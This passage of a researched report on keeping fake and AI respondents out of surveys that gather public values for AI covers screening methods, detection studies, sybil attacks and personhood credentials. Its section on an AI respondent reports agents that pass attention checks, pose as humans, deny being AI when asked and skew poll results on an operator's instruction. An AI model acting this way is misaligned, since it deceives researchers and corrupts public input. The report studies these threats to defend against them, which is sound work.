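Trap questions ask about things almost nobody has done. Pew asked respondents whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist, and whether they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. These questions appeared early and resembled the ones surveys use to decide who qualifies. Later, Pew asked whether respondents had visited the International Space Station or served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built. Between 6 and 10 per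 cent said yes to each question, and 18 per cent said yes to at least one.

Automated prescreening takes place before the survey opens. CloudResearch's product, Sentry, uses a few short questions to detect inattention and indiscriminate yes answers. It also checks whether a written answer fits its question, and checks the person's device, location and browser. Sentry normally blocks anyone who fails, but for this study it let everyone through so that Pew could compare them. Nearly half, 5,369 people, failed at least one check.

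Voter-file matching compares respondents with a commercial database of almost all registered American voters. Pew asked respondents for their name and home address, and 49 per cent agreed. Of those, 73 per cent matched a record on name, address, age and sex. Keeping only the matches would have removed 64 per cent of the sample.

Pew then checked the quality of what remained. It counted people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which an honest person would hardly ever do. It also showed the answer options for 13 questions in opposite orders to two random halves of the sample. Attentive people choose the same answer in either order, but inattentive people tend to pick whichever comes first. On one immigration question, 43 per cent took the stricter view when it came first and 34 per cent when it came second.

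| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions: all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Yes to 10 or more: ages 18 to 29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Yes to 10 or more: Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
| Average advantage of the option listed first: all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
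| Advantage of the first option: ages 18 to 29 | 11 points | 4 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| Advantage of the first option: Hispanic adults | 12 points | 5 points | 6 points | 16 points |
| Irrelevant or nonsensical written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | almost unchanged |

Trap questions score best on the yes-answer measure partly because they remove people for saying yes. The order of the options is a fairer test because none of the three methods uses it. On that measure, trap questions and prescreening did about equally well, although prescreening removed 3,406 more people. This suggests that many of the extra people removed were genuine, though Mercer acknowledges having no way to tell which ones.

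Removing false respondents made at least one result less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48 per cent, although Trump had won by about 2 points. Harris led by 3 points after screening with trap questions, by 6 after prescreening and by 7 after voter-file matching. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus ones had hidden this by saying that they voted for the winner. A survey result that matches a known figure is therefore weak evidence that its respondents are real.

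### Why matching names made the data worse

Asking for a name and address drove away careful people, who guard their privacy. Only 3 per cent of respondents who declined to give their details answered yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who agreed. Matching discarded everyone who declined, along with honest people who were not registered to vote.

Comparing the details with the voter file then did little to reduce the share of bogus respondents. People with 10 or more yes answers made up 12 per cent of those who matched, the same as among everyone who had given their details. Mercer concludes that many bogus respondents supplied details good enough to match a real voter, though the details may have belonged to someone else.

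The method suits a campaign pollster who wants only registered voters and their voting history. A developer collecting values from minorities has more reason to worry, because a member of a persecuted religion has more to lose by giving a home address than someone who lies about their religion under a borrowed name. Stronger identity credentials could stop people from borrowing names but would not by themselves make honest people willing to take part.

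### What the other checks look at

Survey companies have long removed people who finish too fast or who choose the same option throughout. Mercer reports that these checks miss most bogus respondents, and that many attention checks confuse legitimate respondents. Most newer checks look for signs that a respondent is careless, automated or taking part twice.

Written answers reveal careless respondents because a reply has to fit its question. Pew asked what respondents would like politicians to know about their own situation. Some typed random letters, some wrote praise such as "Good service", and one wrote "Pizza". Pew's researchers classified 1,200 answers by hand and used them to refine instructions for a language model, which sorted the rest and agreed with the human coding 89 per cent of the time. Written answers were also the most common reason for failing Sentry, with problems in 70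 per cent of the failures. Language models have weakened this check more than any other, because anyone can now use one to produce a relevant, fluent answer in seconds.

Device and location checks detect several responses from one internet address, or signs that a person is hiding their location. In Pew's sample, 10 per cent of the people who failed Sentry shared an internet address with another respondent, and 7 per cent failed its checks for fraudulent behaviour. Verasight's *Solving the Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* describes a stricter panel, whose members need a mobile number from a major US carrier and must keep answering from the place where they registered.

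Verasight also compares a member's answers across surveys and looks for implausible changes in age, voter registration or family size. A project that surveys each person only once would need the recruiter's records to do this. The check catches people who forget their earlier answers, but it would miss someone who claims the same false ethnicity in every survey. It might also flag an honest person whose profile is out of date.

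Behavioural checks record how participants enter their answers. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests looking for pasted text and for mouse pointers that jump from one place to another. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, built a realistic survey about privacy and found that copying and pasting were a relatively reliable sign that a person had used a language model. People have less reason to paste when they compare AI responses, because those comparisons are multiple-choice questions. The Vienna guide also warns that researchers should log only the pattern of input, never its sensitive content, and that checks on IP addresses need care under EU data protection law.

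None of these checks verifies that respondents belong to the groups they claim. A careful impostor who uses one account and one device and answers consistently passes all of them.

### An AI respondent that passes the checks

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built and tested a fully automated survey respondent. The program, which used OpenAI's o4-mini model, could read a survey page, choose an answer and enter it in a humanlike way. For each survey, it received a random identity, including age, gender, race, education level, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would agree with them.

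The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type the number 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its answers also suited its assigned identity. It identified 95.5 per cent of US state capitals when its persona had a postgraduate degree, and 30 per cent when its persona had not finished high school. Its overall score of 74.8 per cent was higher than most people could achieve, and Westwood notes that such unrealistic knowledge might reveal the program.

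The most important detail for group data is that the race the program declared was drawn at random. A human impostor has to decide to lie and then remember the lie, but a program can declare any group with no extra effort. Its answers then follow a language model's predictions of how a member of that group would answer, so they look more consistent than those of real people and may repeat stereotypes about the group. Westwood also showed that an operator can instruct the program to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

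The recruitment company Prolific objected in a Research Live article, *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, that the program had beaten only the easy tests. The objection is partly fair, because purpose-built detection tools do more than ask attention questions, but most projects use the easy tests. A language model would easily pass Zhang and colleagues' attention tests, for example. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

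Later tests show that whether an agent admits to being an AI depends largely on its instructions. Xu and Malkin had several browser agents, which operate web pages for a user, take their survey. The agents varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer a survey meant for people. Westwood had told his program to behave like a human, and seven of the nine other models he tried kept up the pretence when asked directly. The fact that some agents identify themselves therefore offers little protection against an operator who is trying to deceive.

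Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, compared human answers to three real surveys with answers that several language models produced in different ways. Existing software for detecting AI-written text easily recognised simple uses, such as asking a chatbot to write a reply, but did little better than guessing when an agent imitated a whole respondent with a consistent identity. A method that combined several traces of the agent's behaviour scored 0.14 higher on average than the best existing detector. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers add that carefully worded instructions can remove individual traces.

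### How many respondents are AI

Agents that can pass the checks may still be rare in actual surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Almost all the agents it found were on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Retraction Watch's account of the study, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (April 2026), puts the rates at about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1 per cent of about 4,800 from the other sources.

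Even the suspicious responses probably did not come from language models. They showed poor comprehension and contradicted themselves, like responses from the simple scripts of earlier years. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality.

Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not let them examine the tool. In a trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and cleared all 124 that humans had completed. Even with no errors in 124 human surveys, the tool could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4 per cent, so false alarms alone could produce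 a rate of 1 per cent. The trial also covered only five agents, one of them Prolific's own, so it does not show how well the tool would detect an agent built to avoid it.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested seven platforms and found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its AI detection tests, depending on the platform. Only 2.4 per cent of people who took the tests in person failed them. This comparison may make the tests look more accurate than they are, because people answering in front of a researcher probably concentrate harder than people answering at home for a small fee. Some of the 41 per cent could be inattentive humans, or humans who asked a chatbot for help.

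Claims to have found AI agents in existing data have also proved weak. One group of researchers suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of unusual response times. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's argument that such patterns cannot prove bots were present, but they still regard online behavioral studies as vulnerable.

The most direct evidence concerns real participants who consult a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific with the times of 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model judged whether ChatGPT had helped with each study. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it for a study at least once, it had contributed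 to only 1 per cent of submissions, and the rate did not rise. Of the assisted submissions, 64 per cent came from 21 people.

More than three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not see, so the true rate could be higher. But frequent ChatGPT users are probably more likely than other workers to use it on a study. For preference data, the kind of question matters more than the overall rate. About 55 per cent of the assisted submissions involved help with subjective answers, such as attitudes and preferences, and 53 per cent involved help with ratings, choices or exact answers. Prolific's detector for language-model text covers only open-ended questions.

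Workers who used AI also ran almost no financial risk. Researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. For 60 of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI and that researchers had decided on payment, and researchers paid for all 60. Because a few workers produced most of the assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers' records across many studies as well as their individual answers. They also want safeguards to cover ratings and choices, not only written text.

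### Accounts in the hands of people abroad

Many respondents whom researchers call bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes two studies that traced most data quality problems to poor research methods or fraudulent users in non-English-speaking countries. CloudResearch's *AI Bots and the Real Threat to Online Research Data Quality* likewise points to click farms, organised groups of people who complete surveys for money. It puts the share of fraudulent or unusable responses at 30 to 40 per cent. CloudResearch sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate includes much more than foreign accounts.

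A survey that pays an ordinary British or American rate can be worth a great deal to someone in a poorer country, but the site may admit only British or American residents. That person can disguise their location, or buy or rent an account from someone who qualifies. The trade in accounts is hard to measure because an account looks much the same after a successful sale.

A transferred account adds one bad respondent to any study, but in a project about group values it can also add false labels, because the profile still gives the original owner's age, ethnicity, religion and country. These details may all have been true of the owner. Judging workers on their past record does not solve this, because a good record makes an account more valuable to a buyer. A sudden change of device, location or writing style is a better clue, though people also move house and replace their phones. Writing style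 is also becoming less useful because, as CloudResearch notes, a click-farm worker with limited English can now use AI to write fluent, relevant answers.

Some of these impostors may come from countries whose views developers struggle to collect. If a project pays only residents of rich countries, people elsewhere can earn the fee only by lying about where they live, and the project then records their opinions under the wrong country.

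### The British vaping consultation

People who submit false responses to gain influence leave different traces from those who do it for money. Between October and December 2023, the UK government asked the public about plans to restrict smoking and vaping. Anyone could answer online, and respondents were not paid. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials received 118,756 responses, identified 90,835 as coming from automated programs, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

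Officials said the data in the fraudulent responses did not fit the order of pages that a person filling in the form by hand would follow. Many of the responses were also duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later made a freedom of information request, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports their findings. All the flagged responses consisted of ticked boxes with no written text, and all but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9 per cent of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6 per cent of the unflagged responses supported them.

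Maani and Gilmore could not verify the flags because the health department has not disclosed its exact methods and refused to release technical and demographic data, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. They also could not establish who sent the responses, although they considered the pattern consistent with a coordinated campaign. Newspapers blamed AI, but Maani and Gilmore did not identify the technology, and an ordinary script could have ticked three boxes.

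The responses could also have come from a campaign website that collected clicks from real supporters and submitted the forms from its own computers. Those responses would have shown the same published signs: they would have been near-identical, skipped pages of the form and come from few addresses. The government calls the responses unambiguously automated, which would still be true in that case, but some would have had a real person behind them. Only the withheld data could show whether this happened.

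The campaign was also much larger than it needed to be. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question about disposable vapes, between 16,500 and 22,200 fake opponents would have been enough to erase the majority, depending on how many of those outside the majority were undecided. A smaller, slower campaign with varied answers would have been harder to notice. Maani made a similar point to the Guardian about future campaigns, saying "what we can't catch, we don't know about."

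Some campaigns work through real people rather than fake respondents. During a European Union consultation on tobacco rules, the tobacco company Philip Morris offered the public an AI tool that wrote objections for them. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from the French anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, describes how the company advertised the tool on posters in tobacconists' shops and in emails to customers, with its own name only in small print. According to DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, the company called the campaign a legitimate contribution and denied steering the responses. Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped opponents of the rules but offered nothing to supporters. A smoker who used the tool would probably pass a bot check, and it is debatable whether they should fail it.

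### How many flags are wrong

When fake respondents are rare, even an accurate test can flag more genuine people than fakes. Suppose a test flags 95 per cent of fake respondents and 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 18 per cent of a sample of 1,000 are fake, the test flags 171 of the 180 fakes and 41 of the 820 genuine people, so 19 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 1 per cent are fake, it flags 9 or 10 fakes and about 50 genuine people, so 84 per cent of its flags are wrong.

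| Fake share of the sample | Fakes flagged per 1,000 people | Genuine people flagged per 1,000 | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | Fake share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 18% | 171 | 41 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% | 5% |

Both rates in the example are close to real ones. Pew's trap questions flagged 18 per cent of an opt-in sample, and Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance in 1 per cent of submissions on Prolific. A researcher who used this test to refuse payment for AI-assisted submissions on Prolific would wrongly accuse about five workers for every one who had used AI.

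Flagging only people who fail two tests can greatly reduce wrong flags. If the tests make unrelated errors, only 0.25 per cent of genuine people fail both, compared with about 90 per cent of fakes. When 1 per cent of respondents are fake, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 84 to 22 per cent. In practice, the errors are often related. For example, a person with limited English may misread a trap question and also paste a written answer from a translation program.

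A low rate of false respondents in the whole sample can hide a high rate in one group. The 2 per cent group in the earlier example had 20 real members and about 29 impostors. If every impostor answered carelessly, removing the people flagged by the test would leave 19 members and one or two impostors. If half of the impostors answered as carefully as genuine people, the test would flag that half no more often than genuine people, and impostors would make up about 43 per cent of the group after the flagged people were removed.

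The genuine respondents a test wrongly flags are unlikely to be a random sample. Checks for duplicate internet addresses can flag families, students in shared housing and people who use a library computer. Location checks can flag people who hide their whereabouts because their religion or politics puts them in danger. Checks for normal typing and mouse movement may flag people who dictate their answers or use other assistive software. Voter files leave out non-citizens and many people who have never registered.

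In Pew's study, trap questions flagged respondents who identified as Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than those who identified as non-Hispanic White, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer warns against concluding that Hispanic people are poor survey-takers, because many of those flagged had probably claimed the identity falsely. Researchers cannot tell from these figures how many real Hispanic respondents the checks removed. To find out, they would need a group whose identity they had confirmed independently.

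Unequal errors can quickly shrink a small group. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine people overall but 20 per cent of those who answer in a second language, a group of 20 such people loses four members instead of one. After the vaping study, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos said that barriers that keep bots out also make it harder for real people to take part. A developer can at least measure the effect by calculating each group's results with and without the flagged respondents. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on the test, and the developer can look into the flagged cases before deciding whose answers to discard.

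## Making sure each participant is one real person

The checks in the previous section look for signs of carelessness or automation while people take a survey. A project can also try to prevent sybil attacks by verifying, before anyone answers, that each account belongs to a different person.

### Why someone has to be trusted

The term "sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper on networks of computers that communicate only through messages. The paper makes assumptions that favour the defender, namely that every message arrives and no attacker can break the encryption. Even so, a computer has only three ways to learn whether two accounts have different owners. It can rely on a trusted authority, test the accounts itself, or let other accounts vouch for them. Douceur proved that an attacker can defeat testing and vouching unless very demanding conditions hold.

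The only direct test is a task that one owner could not complete for two accounts at once. In Douceur's main example, the tester sends each account a random number. The account's owner must find digits to put before and after it so that a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length output, gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. The owner can find these digits only by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but the tester can check an answer in one step.

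This test has two weaknesses. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power to solve, so an attacker with 50 times that power can pass as 50 people. An attacker can also solve puzzles one after another. If a puzzle takes a phone ten minutes and a survey stays open for two weeks, one phone can solve 2,016 puzzles. To prevent this, every account would have to solve its puzzle at the same time.

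Vouching fails in a similar way. If a project admits anyone three participants vouch for, three dishonest participants can admit as many fakes as they like. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, one dishonest person can also approach each separate group of three under a new name, gaining 333 accounts from 1,000 honest participants.

Testing and vouching therefore work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all tests happen simultaneously, and each participant must be vouched for by more people than there are dishonest participants. Douceur proved that attacks succeed when these conditions fail. The further claim that no large system can meet them is an empirical judgement, but it is hard to dispute for a survey that people answer on their own devices over several weeks.

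Unlike the computers in Douceur's model, a survey organiser can choose an authority to certify identities, but that authority must then give each person only one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that trusted certification is the only approach that could stop these attacks completely, and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring one identity per person. Some projects depend on an authority without noticing. For example, a project that accepts one account per phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers each person can have, which they have little reason to do.

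### Making each account cost something

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) concludes that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys can't show that their holders are different people, because they are too easy to collect in bulk. It cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022, a range wide enough to suggest that little is known about the trade.

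A fee works badly when the project pays participants. PRISM's participants earned about £10.50 each. A £5 fee would still leave a profit of about £5.50 on every extra account, while a fee above £10.50 would make honest participants lose money by taking part. Someone who wants influence would probably consider £65 a low price for thirteen accounts at £5 each.

A refundable deposit deals with the timing problem if the project holds it until the end, because nobody can use the same £50 for two accounts at once. It does not address unequal resources, however. A company could easily put down £650 for thirteen accounts, but many of the people whose views developers most lack could not afford even one deposit.

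Another possible safeguard is to require human effort. CAPTCHAs, the picture and text puzzles that websites use to block bots, were meant to require a person's attention. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues noted in *SybilGuard* (2008) that attackers could copy the puzzles to their own websites for visitors to solve. According to Adler and colleagues, by 2024 bots could pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each puzzle, and AI systems could solve them directly.

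### Documents and bodies

A document check relies on identification that a state has already issued. The participant presents a passport, identity card or tax number, and the checker confirms that it is genuine, records the number and rejects any second attempt to use it. The check is only as reliable as the state's limit of one document per person. A person with two nationalities, for example, may hold two passports and could register with each.

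How a checker reads an identity document matters as much as the document itself. Many passports and national identity cards contain a chip with data digitally signed by the issuing state, which a phone can authenticate. Identity cards in the United States often lack such a chip, and remote checks rely on a photo or video instead. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person with a driving licence, and that attackers can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

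Biometric systems measure a part of the body, such as the iris, and give the person a credential if the measurement doesn't closely match any already on file. The best known is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, which scans irises with a purpose-built device called the Orb. A major advantage of biometrics is that nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, whereas about 850 million people have no official identity document.

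A system that compares each newcomer with everyone already on file will wrongly refuse a larger share of applicants as it grows. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. With 10 million people on file, a new applicant has about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal. If the error rate is ten times higher for one ethnic group, the system would wrongly refuse nearly 10 per cent of its applicants. These rates are hypothetical, but Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy may differ between demographic groups.

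A project that accepts biometric credentials also has to trust the scanner. World has published the design of its iris scanner, the Orb, so outsiders can inspect it, but they cannot tell from the design whether a particular device has a hidden back door. The people being scanned take a longer-lasting risk, because they cannot replace their irises if the data leaks.

### Networks of mutual trust

SybilGuard uses a map of which people trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives, and tries to do without documents, scanners or a central authority. An attacker can create thousands of accounts and link them to one another freely, but must deceive a real person to get each link to an honest user. The fake accounts therefore form a large cluster with only a few links to the rest of the map.

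To exploit this pattern, each account sends routes of a fixed length from person to person. An account always forwards routes that arrive from one friend to the same other friend, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together afterward. An honest user accepts another account if enough of the two accounts' routes cross, as honest people's routes almost always do. Routes from the fake accounts must pass through the few links to honest users, where they merge, and this limits how many fakes the user can accept.

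SybilGuard caps the number of fakes per deceptive link at the length of its routes, which is about 2,000 in a simulated network of a million people. Five hundred deceptive links could therefore produce as many fakes as there are honest users. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the cap to about 10 per link, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 links to do this. The paper also proved that its cap grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest users, and that no method based on the same property of social networks could do much better.

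That property is fast mixing, which means that a fairly short random walk from friend to friend can end almost anywhere in the network. The SybilLimit team tested three real networks, including Friendster and LiveJournal, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil Defenses in Mobile Social Networks*, cite growing evidence that other networks do not mix quickly, especially when only links based on strong trust are counted. SybilGuard needs such links because people accept casual friend requests from strangers. On the Chinese network Renren, many fake accounts had befriended real users and had few links to one another, so a cap of 10 fakes per link would have stopped hardly any of them.

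These methods work poorly for collecting values. People who register on a paid survey site mostly do not know each other, so there is no map to analyse. A small religious community could also look suspicious, because its members may know one another well and have few ties to outsiders, which is roughly the pattern that fake accounts form.

### Everyone in a room at the same time

Adler and colleagues mention "pseudonym parties", in-person events that give people a credential without asking for their names. In the simplest version, several venues close their doors at the same time and each person inside receives one token. Nobody can collect two tokens, because that would require being in two places at once. This comes closer to Douceur's conditions than any puzzle does, because each person has exactly one body and everyone is tested at the same time.

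The weak point is the organiser, who could hand out extra tokens or count people who never came. Attending would also be hard for people with caring duties, disabilities or shift work, and members of a persecuted group might not want to be seen there. OpenAI's study covered 19 countries, and a single event for all of them would take place in the middle of the night for some.

In the earlier example of a 20-member group, 13 false votes reversed the majority. The table shows what one person would need in order to get 13 accounts under each method.

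| Method | What the participant provides | What the project learns | What 13 accounts require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | a code received by text message | someone controls the number | 13 numbers |
| Refundable deposit | £50 until the project ends | someone could spare £50 | £650 |
| Computing puzzle, at any time | ten minutes of a phone's processing | some device did the work | one phone for about two hours |
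| Passport chip | a passport held against a phone | nobody has used this passport before | 13 passports |
| Iris scan | a visit to a scanner | no close match is on file | 13 people willing to be scanned |
| Trust network (SybilLimit) | links to people who trust them | their routes cross those of honest users | two deceptive links, at about 10 fakes each |
| In-person event | attendance at a fixed hour | one body was present | 13 people, or a dishonest organiser |

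### Personhood credentials

A project that checks passports itself ends up with a file linking people's names to their religion and politics. A personhood credential keeps the names separate from those details. An issuer, such as a government, charity or company, checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential they can use with many services.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements. First, an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and must either make it expire or regularly check that the original holder still has it. Second, it must be impossible to trace how people use their credentials. Each service sees only a pseudonym unique to that service, and cannot match it to the person's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if services and issuers pool their records.

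The proposal assumes that AI systems cannot pass for people in the physical world or break the cryptography. Anyone who broke the cryptography could forge credentials in bulk, so that assumption needs regular review.

The paper describes gathering public input on AI systems as an emerging case for keeping out people with several false personas. Two of its authors, Hitzig and Siddarth, also worked on CoVal and the public constitution described in the first section. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that led World ID's early development. The paper discloses the connection and says it endorses no particular system, but an OpenAI project that required World ID would still raise the obvious question of why OpenAI chose that supplier.

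Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but the limit does not apply across issuers. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution can exclude someone or gather everyone's data. However, if a project accepts three issuers, one person can take part three times under pseudonyms that the project cannot link. Five people, with 15 credentials between them, could then cast the 13 false votes. Accepting only one issuer prevents this but excludes everyone that issuer does not serve.

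### How the proof hides its holder

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a personhood credential, the process has four steps:

1. The participant's phone creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key.
2. The issuer confirms that the person has not enrolled before and adds the public key to a list.
3. When the person joins a project, the phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list.
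4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the private key and the project's name, and proves that it did so correctly. The same person always gets the same pseudonym in that project, so a second attempt fails.

A toy version of step 3 shows how this is possible. Each power or product is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The private key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. The phone picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The project replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the phone subtracts 22 and sends 3. The project checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ have the same remainder. Both leave 8, so the proof is valid.

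A cheat who knew the challenge in advance could pass without the private key by choosing the final answer first and working backwards to a suitable opening number, so the project picks the challenge only after receiving the opening number. The exchange reveals nothing about the key, because someone without it could have written an identical record by the same method.

The same trick hides which public key belongs to the participant. The phone runs the exchange for every key on the list, each with its own challenge, and the challenges must add up to the number the project chose. The phone picks the challenges for other people's keys itself and works backwards. The last challenge must then be whatever number completes the sum, and the phone can answer it only with a real private key. The project receives a valid exchange for every key and cannot tell which one was genuine. Real systems use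 enormous numbers, and they usually use more compact proofs because a list may contain millions of keys.

A participant who proves anonymously that they are a real person may still be easy to identify once they state their age, religion, ethnicity and country, particularly if they belong to a group as small as the two Indigenous annotators in Community Alignment. Websites can also recognise people by their browsers.

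Privacy also makes some other safeguards harder. Several of the survey checks in the previous section compare a person's answers or record across studies. A recruiter could still do this for its own studies if each participant kept one pseudonym, but two recruiters could not combine their records. If someone loses the phone that holds their credential, an issuer that keeps no record of who holds which credential cannot cancel it. The issuer must either make the owner wait until the credential expires or risk leaving them with two.

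The proof also doesn't protect a project from a dishonest issuer, who could add invented people's keys to the list. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. The danger is greatest when the issuer is a government that wants chatbots to adopt its position on some subject, since it could invent as many citizens as it needed and nobody could trace them. Outsiders could detect the fraud if the list had more keys than the country has adults, but they would miss a few hundred invented ones.

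### What exists in late 2026

World ID has expanded, but it is hard to say how many people can use it to prove they are human. Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the project made its identity app far more widely available in October 2026. Users must still visit an Orb to obtain proof of being human, so the number of countries where they can download the app overstates the system's reach.

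The World Foundation has money to expand further. It raised $52.5 million in July, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Other developers can use some of World's technology. McConvey's *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (2026) describes free software for creating zero-knowledge proofs on phones, for uses such as age checks.

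Adler and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have investigated World's data collection, and that some governments restricted it but later lifted the restrictions. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying people for iris scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. The objection also matters for value collection, since a paid study that required a scan would be offering money for it too.

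Other identity companies face similar risks. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Yoti withdrew its identity app from Spain after the data protection regulator fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would receive no updates, and an appeal could bring it back. A project that relied on a single issuer could lose access to a whole country halfway through.

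The European Union's public alternative is behind schedule. Every member state was due to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, by 24 December 2026. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a senior Latvian official says practically no country will meet the deadline and that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

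The wallet will be optional, and state registers will back its contents, so it could become a strong basis for personhood credentials. People disagree about whether it will keep users' activity untraceable. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups warn the safeguards are not ready and the system could make Europeans easier to track.

No report on the value collections described in the first section mentions asking participants for a personhood credential. The closest equivalent among the survey companies is Verasight's rule about mobile numbers. World's recent products are aimed at other customers, such as the banks described in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

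### Rented credentials and absent owners

A credential shows that a person enrolled. It cannot show that the same person is now answering the questions.

Renting a credential could be cheap, because the study's payment would cover the cost. Suppose a study pays £10.50 for 70 minutes, as PRISM did. An attacker offers a credential holder £3 to spend two minutes logging in and handing over the session. The holder earns ten times as much per minute as an honest participant, and the attacker keeps the other £7.50 and gets the vote. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit how often people can use a credential. They give no figures for the sale or rental of credentials, but compare it to the trade in social media accounts.

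Even so, a limit of one account per credential means an attacker needs a separate credential for every account. The sender of the 90,835 automated responses to the British vaping consultation would have needed credentials from 90,835 people. The protection is much weaker for a small group, where 13 rentals at £3 each would be enough. If credentials expire often, an attacker has to pay again, but honest holders also have to renew more often.

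Coercion is as hard to detect as account rental. An employer could tell staff to log in and then answer for them, or stand behind them while they vote. Polling booths protect voters against this, but nobody supervises people voting on their phones at home. This is then a problem of collusion and vote buying, which a later section covers.

A holder can also log in and let an AI agent act for them. Adler and colleagues count this among the benefits of personhood credentials, because a website could confirm that a real person stands behind an agent. World is developing checks for the same purpose. But a survey of human values needs a guarantee that a person formed the opinions it collects. The Prolific workers who used ChatGPT to answer questions about their attitudes were real people, so a personhood check would presumably have admitted them all. A project could repeat the check at random moments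 during the survey, but this would only confirm that the person was nearby.

### Who is shut out

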